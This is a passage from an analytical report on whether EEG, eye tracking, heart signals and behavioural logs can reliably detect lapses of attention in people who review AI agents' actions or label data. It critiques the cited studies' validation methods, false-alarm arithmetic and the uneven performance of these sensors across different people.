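The mean vigilance score was 0.42 without the adaptive system and 0.51 with it, a statistically significant difference. The share of time that the software classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. The score declined during both simulations, by 50% without the adaptive system and by 21% with it.

Using these figures as evidence that the system works is circular, because the system was acting on the same score that improved. If a "vigilance score" measured only mouse movement, and the system assigned work that required clicking whenever the mouse was still, the score would rise even if people were no more vigilant. Something similar may have happened here, since the classifier had learned to associate high vigilance with minutes in which someone asked about the traffic, and the system responded to low scores by asking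 about the traffic.

Di Flumeri and colleagues checked the score against other measures. Controllers looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with the adaptive system, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). But this may be because they had to accept new aircraft by hand whenever the automation was reduced, which is hard to do without looking at them. With the adaptive system, they also made fewer fixations per second (4.3 against 4.6). The researchers interpret this as more careful looking, but acknowledge that more fixations could equally indicate more active monitoring. Questionnaires about mind-wandering and workload showed no significant differences.

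The team did not test whether the controllers did their job better. The abstract mentions performance measures, but according to the discussion, the team could not measure performance because the controllers had nothing to do under full automation. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns, and members of the team had patented the scoring method.

The researchers propose a comparison that is still missing, a simulation in which the automation hands work back at random times. People may well stay more alert if they regularly get something to do. If random handovers worked equally well, a timer could trigger them and the electrodes would be unnecessary.

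### Detecting errors in flight

Logged mistakes are a better test of a sensor, because they don't depend on the score. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (McGuire and Moshfeghi, 2025) collected them from nine commercial pilots in a light aircraft. Another pilot did the flying, including spirals that doubled everyone's apparent weight. The participants used a tablet to track convoys from radio messages, classify ground targets and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. They wore an EEG cap and a chest-strap heart monitor. Only four also wore eye-tracking glasses, because the others needed prescription lenses.

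The software had to distinguish one-second stretches of data around errors from those without errors. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would have been right half the time. The software was right 87.8% of the time with EEG, 82.5% with eye tracking and 51.5% with heart signals.

These headline figures come from five-fold cross-validation. The researchers divide the data into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. An employer would want to know how accurate the model is for people whose data it wasn't trained on. McGuire and Moshfeghi tested this by leaving out one pilot at a time, and accuracy was almost as high, at 86.8% for EEG and 81.6% for eye tracking. This is reassuring, but the small drop is hard to interpret because the paper calls the five-fold test "within-subject" while also describing it as keeping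 pilots separate. If pilots were kept separate, both tests used unfamiliar pilots.

High accuracy on new pilots doesn't show what the model detected. Pilots made more errors when the task was harder, but the error-free stretches came evenly from all conditions, so a model could beat guessing just by detecting when the task was hard. The model also classified errors after they had happened. EEG shows a characteristic response within half a second of a mistake, which is useful if the person has some sense that something went wrong. A supervisor who approves a malicious command because it looks routine probably doesn't suspect anything, so her EEG may show little response.

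### Heart rate and skin conductance

Heart and skin measures track arousal, the body's general state of activation, because the nerves that prepare the body for action also act on the heart and the sweat glands. At rest, signals through the vagus nerve keep the heart slow and make the gaps between beats vary, partly in time with breathing. Under stress or effort these signals weaken, so the heart usually speeds up and beats more evenly. Heart-rate variability measures how much the gaps vary, for example as their standard deviation. Arousal also makes people sweat slightly, which raises skin conductance because salty moisture conducts electricity. Two electrodes on the fingers measure this by passing a small current between them.

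Neither measure shows what caused the arousal. A labeler's pulse may rise because she has found a dangerous answer, or because her manager has walked in. Bjegojević and colleagues add that heart-rate variability reacts more slowly than EEG, so it is less suitable for catching brief lapses.

The poor result for heart signals in the airborne study may partly reflect this slowness. One second contains only one or two heartbeats, too few to measure variability. McGuire and Moshfeghi also tried windows of five to ten seconds, with no more success. They blame the physical demands of flight, but they report a single figure of about 52% for the ground and the air together, so heart signals can't have done very well on the ground either. Heart signals might still be used to follow arousal over several minutes, which is less ambitious than detecting single errors.

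### New people, new days, new tasks

EEG classifiers often do much worse outside the conditions in which they were trained. Published figures hide this partly because of how researchers divide their data into training and test sets. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that EEG readings taken close together share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact. If neighbouring seconds are split between the two sets, the model can score well by matching these shared features instead of detecting the mental state.

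White and Power (2023) showed this in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, using EEG from people watching emotional film clips. They swapped the labels on half the clips, so the labels no longer matched the emotions. A sound test should then give about 50% accuracy. Ordinary cross-validation gave 92.1% in one comparison, slightly more than the 90.9% it gave with the correct labels. The model had evidently learned to recognise individual clips.

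Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of the problem in 74 people doing easy and hard versions of a memory task. They compared a test on shuffled data with a more realistic test, in which the model was trained on the first block of each condition and classified later blocks. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a worked example with EEG-like data, where the more realistic test uses people the model was not trained on.

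| Data and method | Training and test data mixed | Test data kept apart | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task, band power (Schroeder and colleagues) | 73.3% | 62.5% (later blocks) | 50% |
| Memory task, more complex method (Schroeder and colleagues) | 85.2% | 65.9% (later blocks) | 50% |
| Worked example (*Model validation in machine learning*) | 97.0% | 71.0% (new people) | 50% |

The realistic test in the memory study also gave the model less training data, but this explains little of the gap, since doubling the data while keeping blocks separate made no significant difference. The flawed test raised the accuracy of the more complex method most, so a buyer who compared products by their advertised accuracy could easily pick the wrong one.

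Accuracy also falls when a model is used on a different day from those it was trained on. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation*, recorded 15 people in three sessions a week apart. Competitors trained their models on the first two sessions, then used them to classify each two-second piece of the third as easy, medium or hard work. The best of ten entries was right 54% of the time, and three did no better than chance, which was 33%. One of those three, at 32%, came from Moshfeghi's group at the University of Strathclyde. It used the same six types of EEG measurement as the later airborne study, though with a different kind of model and goal. The airborne study did not test whether a model trained on one day would work on another.

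Workload classifiers can also fail when the task changes. Ke, Qi and colleagues (2014), in *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task*, wrote that they "crash completely" on a task similar to the one they were trained on. Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface*, still described poor transfer as the normal result. Both teams proposed remedies, so the problem may be solvable. But a person supervising an AI agent can go from reviewing a one-line command to reviewing a ten-page plan within a minute, and a score calibrated on one may be meaningless for the other.

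According to the cockpit review, pilots would probably need personal calibration, perhaps repeated often, because brain activity changes over days and weeks. Repeating the controllers' 15-minute procedure every morning would take up about 3% of an AI overseer's eight-hour day, and much of the procedure is designed to bore the person being calibrated. The review found no pilot-monitoring system of this kind in operational use, although some mines have put EEG sensors in drivers' headwear. Employers would also have to consider that some laws give brain data special protection.

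### Absorbed in what?

Even a score that transferred perfectly would not show what a person is thinking about. Band power measures how strongly large groups of brain cells fluctuate together, averaged over a second or more, and leaves out nearly everything else about their activity. A supervisor absorbed in a command and one absorbed in planning her holiday may both be concentrating hard, with similar theta, alpha and beta power. The people who were slow to click on the gauges may likewise have been concentrating on the wrong task.

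The best counter-evidence is an experiment with Mackworth's clock by Martel and colleagues, which the cockpit review describes. Alpha power increased about ten seconds before people missed a skip of the pointer, probably because their attention had turned inward. That would be enough time for a warning. But a supervisor who stops to remember which server holds the live database is also turning her attention inward, and a warning would interrupt her while she is thinking about her task. According to the review, most research reports averages over groups, which don't show how reliably a monitor could recognise a single lapse in one person.

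Few experiments have used tasks like an overseer's reading. Researchers have mostly used clocks, flashing dots, memory games and simulated cockpits, and none of the EEG experiments described above asked people to review text or code. The cockpit review mentions a study that included a digital lesson with a reading comprehension test. That study measured blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light instead of EEG, and it aimed to detect fatigue rather than whether someone had understood a passage.

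One technique can at least link brain activity to a place on the screen. If part of a display flickers at a fixed rate, the brain's visual response contains the same frequency, and this response is stronger when the person attends to that part. Ladouce and colleagues, whose study is also described in the cockpit review, added a faint 14-hertz flicker to a 45-minute version of Mackworth's clock and found that the response weakened before people missed a signal. A permission prompt could flicker in the same way. This might detect when a supervisor is looking at the prompt but not paying attention to it, which an eye tracker can't do, though it would not show whether she understood that the command deletes the live database.

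## Behavioural traces: response times, mouse movements and reading paths

An employer can log what reviewers do on their computers instead of using cameras and electrodes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, an experiment with chatbot users, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants install a browser extension that recorded every click, scroll, keypress, copy, paste and mouse movement, as well as any idle period of three seconds or more. A coding tool can also record which files a supervisor opened, which tests she ran and what share of requests she approved. Such logs are inexpensive and need no calibration, but most traces have several possible causes.

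| Trace | Usual interpretation | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Short time on an item | Clicking without reading | Expertise, an easy item, a better tool |
| Long time on an item | Careful review | Confusion, slow reading, a phone call |
| Scrolling to the end | Reading the whole text | Looking for the button |
| Long pause | Thinking | Leaving the desk |
| Typing and editing | Engagement with the content | Cosmetic changes |
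| Running tests | Checking the work | Trial and error instead of reading |
| Opening a document | Consulting the evidence | Opening it and looking away |
| High approval rate | Approval fatigue | Requests that are nearly all safe |

Keystrokes can help show whether a person did the work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging the time between keypresses, how long each key stays down and how often people backspace, because a very even rhythm suggests software. Comparing the number of keystrokes with the length of the text can reveal that a labeler pasted in an answer from a chatbot. But a human rhythm doesn't prove that the labeler thought about what they typed, and cheap devices can fake mouse activity.

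### Time per item

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had planted errors in some of the figures. Time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table, whether they judged it correctly or not.

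When the researchers then divided the workers into quarters by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower workers were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This result and the earlier correlation could both be right if some people left the page open while doing something else, because a few very long times can hide a trend in a simple correlation but hardly affect a comparison of quarters. Extra time also had limited benefit, since workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

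Response times seem to reveal little about labelers' preferences either. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models, tested whether people choose faster when they have a strong preference. Within each labeler's own choices, the median correlation between response time and preference strength was only −0.08. In Abdulmumin and colleagues' study of Setswana tweets, the students took about as long over tweets they agreed on as over those they disagreed on.

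A faster review can also be more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check whether court filings meet legal requirements. Users were 6% more accurate with the tool and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. A monitor that treated shorter review times as a warning sign would have flagged these reviews.

### Reading with the mouse

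de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used a method that records reading almost word by word without a camera. They blurred all the text on the screen except for a small area around the cursor, so people had to move the mouse along the lines to read. They recruited 300 native English speakers, each of whom read ten prompts with two chatbot answers and picked the more helpful answer. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains their choices and the path each person took through the text.

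If the end of a command never came into focus, the supervisor can't have read it, which a webcam couldn't establish. But uncovering a word doesn't prove that she took it in. The method also slows people down, which was the main complaint in a pilot study.

In 54% of trials, readers returned to a section they had already left. They went back to the chosen answer in 38% of trials, the rejected answer in 25% and the prompt in 26%. They often decided before reaching the end of an answer. On average they skipped 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one, mostly towards the end.

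Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other, but the association was tiny. The paper gives only a test statistic (χ² = 11.25), which with about 3,000 judgments corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.06. Going back and forth between the two answers was more common among people who disagreed, and that association was about as weak. So returning to a passage can accompany either a final check or indecision.

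People who disagreed also read more slowly, taking 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for those who agreed (7% longer). They moved between sections slightly more often (2.56 times against 2.42), a gap of about a seventh of a standard deviation. Both groups uncovered practically the same share of words (57% and 58%). These small differences are less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated each pair of annotators as independent although the same person appeared in many pairs.

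These differences are too small to judge an individual labeler by, but they are evidence against the assumption that more time means better work. The most likely explanation is that difficult pairs slow everyone down and also cause more disagreement. If so, an employer who rewarded long reading times would partly be rewarding people for being given hard items.

Labelers can also agree and still be wrong. Overall agreement in PreferRead was only 0.25 (1 would be perfect), and the choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Suppose two labelers stop halfway through a fluent answer and prefer it, while a third reads on and finds a false claim in the last sentence. The first two agree, so the careful one looks like the outlier. Since people tended to skip the same part of the text, this could happen fairly often.

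### Predicting a preference from mouse and gaze

Mouse traces also reveal things people haven't chosen to disclose. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse position and webcam gaze of 59 online workers about ten times a second while the workers questioned chatbots on topics of their choice. The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker preferred in each of 695 comparisons.

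Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Adding both mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%, compared with 63% for the mouse alone and 61% for gaze alone. These numbers are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons on which they then tested the model. Without this selection, the model using both was right 61% of the time.

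Much of the value of mouse data seems to come from scrolling. People must put the cursor on a long answer to scroll through it, and they tend to read further in an answer they like. With short answers, the model relied more on gaze.

Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the mouse-based predictions. This improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, as graded by another AI model, compared with 0.11 points for training on workers' stated preferences. Only the predictions came with a confidence level, which the training method could use, so the larger improvement doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences more accurately than workers' own statements.

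For checking labelers, 64% accuracy is poor. An employer who queried every choice that contradicted the model's prediction would query about 36% of honest choices. The privacy problem is more serious, since a company can collect mouse movements from people who never press a feedback button. Chang and colleagues warn that their work may encourage companies to do this without consent.

### Comparing traces with planted errors

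Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, compared behavioural traces directly with attention checks. They built Clover, a tool that suggests the next line of code as a student types. Fifty-five students in a programming course had an hour to solve a standard exercise with it. They did not know that some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that subtracted from a counter when the student needed to add to it. A student who accepted such a line unchanged failed the check.

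Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail a larger share of checks. The correlation was strong (0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students identically). Students who took longer to act on a suggestion after seeing it tended to fail fewer checks, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.26) and, with 55 students, could be due to chance.

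The 0.73 correlation is partly built in, because a student who presses Tab at every suggestion necessarily accepts the bad ones too. The acceptance rate was also informative because students turned down most of Clover's suggestions, ignoring 36 each on average. It would be much less informative about an agent supervisor, who should approve nearly every request anyway.

Running the code, which teachers usually regard as a good habit, was associated with slightly better final results (0.26) but also with more failed checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find faults. That can be sensible when a bad line is easy to undo, but it's dangerous if the line deletes a database. Failing the checks was only weakly related to the final result (−0.17), and the researchers conclude that no single measure reliably captures critical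 engagement.

Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiment looked for more complex patterns. Seventy-seven people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip, using a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give false information and stick to it. People whose work retained more of the false information often pasted whole paragraphs without editing them, up to five or six times a minute on the trip task. Those whose work retained less tended to begin by scrolling through the task instructions, and they edited what they pasted.

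Pauses were harder to interpret. In the ranking task, a long pause followed by typing and deleting in the chat window was typical of some people who relied heavily on the chatbot. Several had doubted an answer, questioned the chatbot about it and been persuaded. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding-agent study, by contrast, people who spent more time without typing were more likely to catch the defect. A monitor that scored every long pause as careful thought would therefore have misclassified some of the chatbot users. Liu and colleagues add that time pressure or lack of expertise could produce the same traces as over-reliance, and that they had too little data to build a predictive model.

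### A minimum reading time

Despite these problems, researchers often discard answers that come too quickly. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image and video ratings, removed responses that took under ten seconds for an image or 30 seconds for a video, limits the researchers had set by doing the task themselves. *SLVMEval* (2026), a test for video generators, was more cautious. It flagged workers who were consistently among the fastest 10%, but also looked for disagreement on easy cases and very low accuracy. Someone reviewed workers with several warning signs before excluding them.

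An employer could instead calculate a limit from reading speed. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and older people and those reading in a second language are slower.

Take a labeling task of average length in PreferRead, with a prompt of 84 words and answers of 142 and 130 words, or 356 words in total. The minimum time is

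356 words / 238 words per minute = 1.5 minutes, or 90 seconds.

This would flag every careful reader who is faster than average, unless the time she spent deciding brought her up to the limit. The employer could avoid flagging most of them by assuming 300 words a minute, which lowers the limit to 71 seconds. The table applies both limits to five invented reviewers, counting only reading time for the first four. The skimmer's speed is an older estimate that Brysbaert quotes.

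| Reviewer | Words read | Words per minute | Time | 90-second limit | 71-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully but fast | 356 | 300 | 71 s | Flagged | Passed |
| Stops 40 words into the shorter answer, which opens with an obvious error | 266 | 238 | 67 s | Flagged | Flagged |
| Skims everything | 356 | 450 | 47 s | Flagged | Flagged |
| Reads slowly and skips the shorter answer | 226 | 175 | 77 s | Flagged | Passed |
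| Looks at her phone, then clicks | 0 | – | 100 s | Passed | Passed |

Both limits flag the skimmer but miss the reviewer with the phone. They also flag the reviewer who sensibly stopped at an obvious error. Lowering the limit clears the fast reader, but it also clears someone who never looked at one of the answers.

The calculation makes even less sense for permission prompts. A command of 12 words gets a minimum of three seconds, and an overseer can easily take that long without reading anything. Reading speeds for prose are also a poor guide to how long it takes to understand a command. An experienced developer may recognise a routine command at a glance but could need several minutes to look up a single unfamiliar option.

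A person's habitual speed is more informative than their speed on a single item. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, counted answers as too fast if they took less than 300 milliseconds a word. Among 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel, the average person answered too fast on 15 of 54 questions, so it would have been unreasonable to treat every fast answer as careless. But people who were persistently fast gave the same answer to every item in a block of questions about twice as often as the others (in 1.9 of eight blocks, compared with 1.0). More than 40% of people aged 18 to 34 were persistently fast, compared with under 5% of those aged 65 and over. A uniform limit would therefore flag mostly younger people, some of whom may simply read faster.

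A safer use of a time limit is to trigger a reminder. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* describes six experiments in which people who answered too quickly saw a message asking them to take their time. They slowed down on later questions and gave fewer identical answers in a row, and one subgroup did better on simple arithmetic. A careful reviewer who gets such a message by mistake loses a few seconds, which is much less harmful than having her work thrown out.

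## Whether the readings predict caught errors

An employer who buys sensors needs to know whether a reviewer's readings differ between the errors she catches and those she misses. To find out, researchers have to plant errors and record sensor data in the same session, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with people using a coding agent.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

The researchers analysed data from 36 people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers. Each person did six short tasks, in which they asked the agent to write a function, checked the result and handed it in. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, one that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee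 correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

In one task, called Billing, the function had to work out what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

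Smart glasses recorded gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing signals, and software logged prompts, typing, cursor movements and test runs. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

### Where the misses happened

Participants resolved the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 65 tasks, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 40 they checked something relevant to the requirements, in 35 the check produced evidence of the defect, in 30 they recognised it, and in 26 they fixed it. They resolved the other two defects without a targeted test.

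The other 43 tasks count as misses, though in four of them the participant saw the defect and failed to fix it.

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| No checking beyond the compulsory checks | 6 | 14% |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | 53% |
| A sensible check, but for a different problem | 5 | 12% |
| Evidence of the defect appeared, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 | 12% |
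| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 9% |

In 37 of the 43 misses, the participant had done some extra checking. Some of these checks were perfunctory, such as spending a few seconds asking the agent to "check" its own code, and closer attention might have helped there. But the participant also had to think of the right test. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what we would expect if many misses came from lack of knowledge, which no attention sensor can detect.

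Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. They did extra checking about as often as before (in 92% and 91% of tasks) but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Counting checks would not have revealed this improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

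### What the instruments recorded

| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect missed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes | Clear difference |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% | Clear difference |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | Reversed when the researchers compared people with themselves |
| Heart and breathing measures | – | – | No reliable difference |
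| Confidence, first round | 4.30 | 4.12 | Little difference |
| Confidence, second round | 4.22 | 3.94 | Little difference |
| Self-rated thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 | Modest difference |

The glasses also had a pulse sensor, but its signal was so noisy that the researchers discarded it. None of the measures from the watch separated resolved defects from missed ones. Physiological arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because people were settling in, while the share of defects they resolved nearly doubled. An employer who took falling arousal as a sign of failing attention would have wrongly judged the first half of the session to be the better one.

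The gaze results were inconsistent. Across all 71 tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect. But the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. After adjusting for time on the task, its position in the session and differences between people, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 1.67 for fixation rate (95% interval 0.87 to 3.22). An odds ratio of 1 means no association, so the true association could be absent or fairly strong. Fixation rates also don't show which lines people looked at. Recording whether their eyes reached the faulty line might have predicted success better.

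People's confidence ratings did not help either. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the one they resolved. People who generally gave high ratings were no more thorough than those who gave low ones.

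### Finding a defect and fixing it both take time

Time on the task had the strongest association with success, with an odds ratio of 5.32 (interval 2.50 to 11.35), but it includes time spent on repairs. Someone who finds a defect has to edit the code or ask the agent for a correction, then test it again, so they take longer than someone who misses it, even if both spent the same time checking. The share of time without typing has a similar weakness, because a person waiting for the agent to make a repair isn't typing.

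The results for individual tasks give a rough test. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect in Billing, where they spent 6.1 minutes on average, the shortest time of the six tasks. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in Conflicts, a task about merging overlapping class times, where they spent 8.7 minutes on average. The 12 people spent about 74 minutes on Billing in total, so the nine who succeeded averaged at most 8.2 minutes, even if the other three took no time. People can therefore fix a defect quickly when it is easy to spot and spend longer on a hard one without finding it, which is further evidence against a minimum review time.

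This does not show how much of the five-minute gap was repair time. A fairer comparison would be between the time each person took to notice the defect and the full time of those who never did. Without that comparison, the study is weak evidence that checking for longer catches more errors. It may be even less relevant to permission prompts, where a supervisor who spots the danger can reject the command with one click.

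The experiment also did not use EEG, and it averaged the heart and breathing measures over whole tasks, which could hide a short lapse at the crucial moment. Tasks took six to ten minutes on average, so the study offers little evidence about how people review after three hours of similar requests. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

### EEG, code reviews and sleepy people

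Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, did record EEG. Sixty computer science students each had two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The researchers also recorded eye movements and, for 34 of the students, heart signals and skin conductance. They scored the code and compared high scores with low ones.

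When students used ChatGPT, the ratio of theta to alpha power, a common EEG measure of mental workload, was at most marginally related to their scores (p = 0.050 early in the task and 0.087 in the middle). Skin conductance was related to performance only when they worked without AI. In the middle of the task, students who blinked more did worse with ChatGPT but better without it, and this reversal remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Blink readings from someone working with an AI could therefore be misleading if the monitor was calibrated on people who write their own code. But these students were writing programs rather than looking for planted errors, so their scores partly measured coding skill.

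Hijazi, Duraes and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Quality Evaluation of Modern Code Reviews Through Intelligent Biometric Program Comprehension*. They used heart-rate variability, pupil size and an inexpensive eye tracker to predict how effectively reviewers found bugs. The predictions were 88% accurate and had a correlation of 0.85 with actual performance. But the model also used the complexity of the code, the reviewer's experience and the time spent on the review, which might predict much of the result by themselves. An employer would need to know how much accuracy drops without the biometric data, and the headline figures don't show this.

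Sensors are better at predicting misses caused by sleepiness. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, describes a 1998 experiment by Dinges and colleagues in which ten people stayed awake for 42 hours and repeatedly took a reaction-time test. PERCLOS tracked their missed responses more accurately than EEG or blink measures did. *Transient Topographical Dynamics of the Electroencephalogram Predict Brain Connectivity and Behavioural Responsiveness* reports that EEG activity just before a sound also helped to predict whether a drowsy person would respond to it.

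But rerunning the wrong example, the commonest kind of failure in the coding-agent study, doesn't require anyone to be sleepy.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a monitor that detects lapses fairly well can raise mostly false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of real lapses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of attentive periods that it leaves unflagged. Neither tells a manager how likely it is that a particular alarm is right. For that she needs the positive predictive value:

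positive predictive value = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

In a hypothetical 480-minute shift, a reviewer's attention lapses in 5% of the minutes, leaving 24 lapsed minutes and 456 attentive ones. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80% flags 80% of the 24 lapsed minutes, or about 19. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 456 attentive minutes, or about 46. Only about 30% of its 65 alarms are real lapses.

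If the specificity is 99%, there are only about five false alarms per shift, and the positive predictive value rises to 81%. Specificity matters so much because the overseer is attentive for most of the shift. Each additional percentage point of specificity removes 4.6 false alarms, while each additional point of sensitivity adds only 0.24 true alarms.

| Lapsed minutes | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
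|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 19 | 46 | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 99% | 19 | 5 | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 90% | 10 | 46 | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 90% | 4 | 48 | 7% |
| 1% | 80% | 99% | 4 | 5 | 45% |

A sensitivity of 40% is close to a real standard, though it may look unfairly low. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which covers drowsiness warnings in cars, normally requires an average sensitivity above 40%, or above 35% in tests on open roads. It requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no minimum specificity, so a system could pass the test and still raise many false alarms.

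A monitor could raise fewer false alarms by waiting for two flagged minutes in a row. If lapses last at least two minutes and the monitor's errors in different minutes are independent, its sensitivity falls from 80% to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% (0.1 × 0.1). The positive predictive value of an alarm then rises from 30% to about 77%. But errors often aren't independent. Software that mistakes a reviewer's habitual squint for drowsiness will probably do so again in the next minute.

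To calculate any of these figures for a real product, someone has to establish which minutes were lapses. For drowsiness, the car regulation has test drivers rate their own sleepiness on a nine-point scale about every five minutes. Self-ratings would not help detect a command that a supervisor approved without taking it in, because she may not know she did so.

Few real lapses coincide with a dangerous request. The earlier example had a reviewer getting one dangerous request every ten working days. If her attention lapses 5% of the time, a dangerous request arrives during a lapse about once every 200 working days, and a monitor with 80% sensitivity flags such a lapse about once every 250 days. Over those 250 days, the monitor with 90% specificity raises about 16,000 alarms, and the one with 99% specificity raises about 6,000.

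This calculation may understate how much the monitor helps. An alarm may prompt a break that prevents later lapses, and a worn-out reviewer may be inattentive for far more than 24 minutes of a shift. But the calculation may also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that an attentive reviewer always catches dangerous requests. Most testers in Anthropic's trial approved the dangerous command even when they met it early.

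### Why thresholds must be personal

The software needs a threshold to raise an alarm, and a threshold that suits one person can be useless for another. Suppose Anna blinks eight times a minute when she is alert and 14 times when she is drowsy, while Ben's rates are 18 and 24. An alarm at 16 blinks a minute would flag Ben all day and never flag Anna. An alarm at four blinks above each person's alert rate would flag both of them only when they are drowsy.

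Real data vary in much the same way. In Burelli and colleagues' study, ChatGPT use and task order explained about 2% of the variation in the number of fixations, and stable differences between students explained another 67%. *Blink-induced changes in pupil dynamics are consistent and heritable* reports that how a person's pupils change size after a blink is stable and partly inherited, and that differences between people can outweigh the effect of drowsiness.

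Expert code reviewers, like expert radiologists, find more errors with less looking, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). A threshold based on novices would therefore flag some of the best reviewers as inattentive.

Applying the same fixation-rate threshold to everyone can be misleading. In the coding-agent study, a low rate was associated with success across all participants, but the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once had higher rates in the task they got right. An employer who flagged high rates would have penalised them for their successful task.

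A personal threshold requires a baseline, which the employer has to record while the reviewer is known to be attentive. If she is short of sleep every morning, the software will treat her tired state as normal.

Dissanayake and colleagues recommend models fitted to each person, but these may not be enough, because their heart and breathing measures did not consistently separate successes from failures even within the same person. A personal threshold can correct for someone's unusual baseline, but it can't separate successes from failures if that person's readings are similar in both.

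### Glasses, eyes and hair

Sensors also record some people less well than others. *Enhancing precision in human neuroscience* reports that contact lenses make eye tracking less accurate, glasses make it less consistent, and narrow eyes have both effects. Downward-pointing eyelashes and small pupils also reduce accuracy, and infrared trackers give noisier readings for blue eyes than for brown ones.

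Some of these problems come from the way a tracker uses reflections. *The Effect of Real-time Headbox Adjustments on Data Quality* explains that glasses and contact lenses can produce reflections that hide the bright spot on the cornea or that the software mistakes for it. Droopy eyelids or narrow eyes can cover the spot or part of the pupil, causing the tracker to lose data. *On-Road Detection of Driver Fatigue and Drowsiness during Medium-Distance Journeys* says that driver-facing camera systems that read facial expressions are also very sensitive to glasses, as well as to head movements and lighting.

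Abe notes that some studies simplify PERCLOS by counting the eye as closed whenever the camera can't find the pupil. Under this rule, a reflection on a reviewer's glasses could cause a false alarm for drowsiness while she is reading carefully.

Suppose the monitor's sensitivity is 80% for everyone, but its specificity is 80% for reviewers who wear glasses and 90% for the rest. In the hypothetical shift above, a reviewer with glasses gets 91 false alarms instead of 46, and only 17% of her alarms are real. If the employer ranks people by their number of alarms, she will look much less attentive than a colleague without glasses who has just as many lapses.

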